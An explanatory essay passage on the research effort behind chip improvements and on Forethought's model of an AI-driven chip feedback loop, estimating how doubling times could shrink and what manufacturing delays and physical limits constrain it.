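Most of this effort probably went into manufacturing rather than the design of particular chips, so its growth is weak evidence about whether designers can use the transistors they get. The 18-fold increase was also gradual. It was spread over about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. Companies could afford this because the market for chips was growing faster than the effort.

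### AI that improves the chips it runs on

The same 14% looks much less discouraging if AI does the research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines a feedback loop in which AI systems design better chips, which run more or better AI researchers. It assumes that AI has taken over *all* the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and it sets aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

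The loop speeds up if the rate at which AI can do research grows faster than the amount of research each doubling of chip performance requires. Suppose one doubling takes two years and doubles the rate at which AI can do research. If the next doubling takes 14% more research, it needs 1.14 ÷ 2 = 0.57 times as long, or about 14 months. At the same rates, the one after that takes about 8 months, and the next less than 5. If each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last, progress would slow down.

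Forethought estimates that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. Bloom's figures give nearly the same ratio, since density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Bloom and colleagues stress that the number of human researchers has to keep growing to keep progress steady, while Forethought asks what happens if the researchers are programs whose number grows along with the chips.

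The historical ratio probably overstates what AI researchers could achieve alone. Human researchers also got more laboratories, test wafers and machines every year, which AI researchers would not get just by thinking faster. Forethought lowers its estimate for this reason and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. It still gives the chip loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself, and a 75% chance if AI also improves its own software. These are rough judgements, and they apply only if the automation is complete. By Amdahl's law, if people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most ten times as fast.

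Manufacturing adds another delay. In the schedule above, 18 months pass between tape-out and a working data centre, so doublings could come every 14 or 8 months only if work on each one began before the previous generation of chips was in use. Forethought expects it to take months to bring new technology into factories and many more to produce a useful number of chips. Building new factories takes years. Forethought expects AI to shorten these delays eventually, but expects software to improve first because training a new model takes only about three months.

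There is also a limit to how far chips can improve. Forethought estimates that they could improve about 100-fold more within current technology, which would take ten years at 1.6-fold a year. It estimates a gain of about a millionfold for chips that operate near the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

Circuit design is the part of this loop that could start soonest. TSMC can often manufacture a new design without changing its factory, whereas ASML has to build an improved machine and a chipmaker has to install it. But designers have less room for improvement when they have to use an existing manufacturing process. Nvidia's engineers increased the amount of 8-bit arithmetic each die can do by about a quarter between the H100 and Blackwell, and AI would have to find much larger gains to keep doubling performance without new manufacturing technology.
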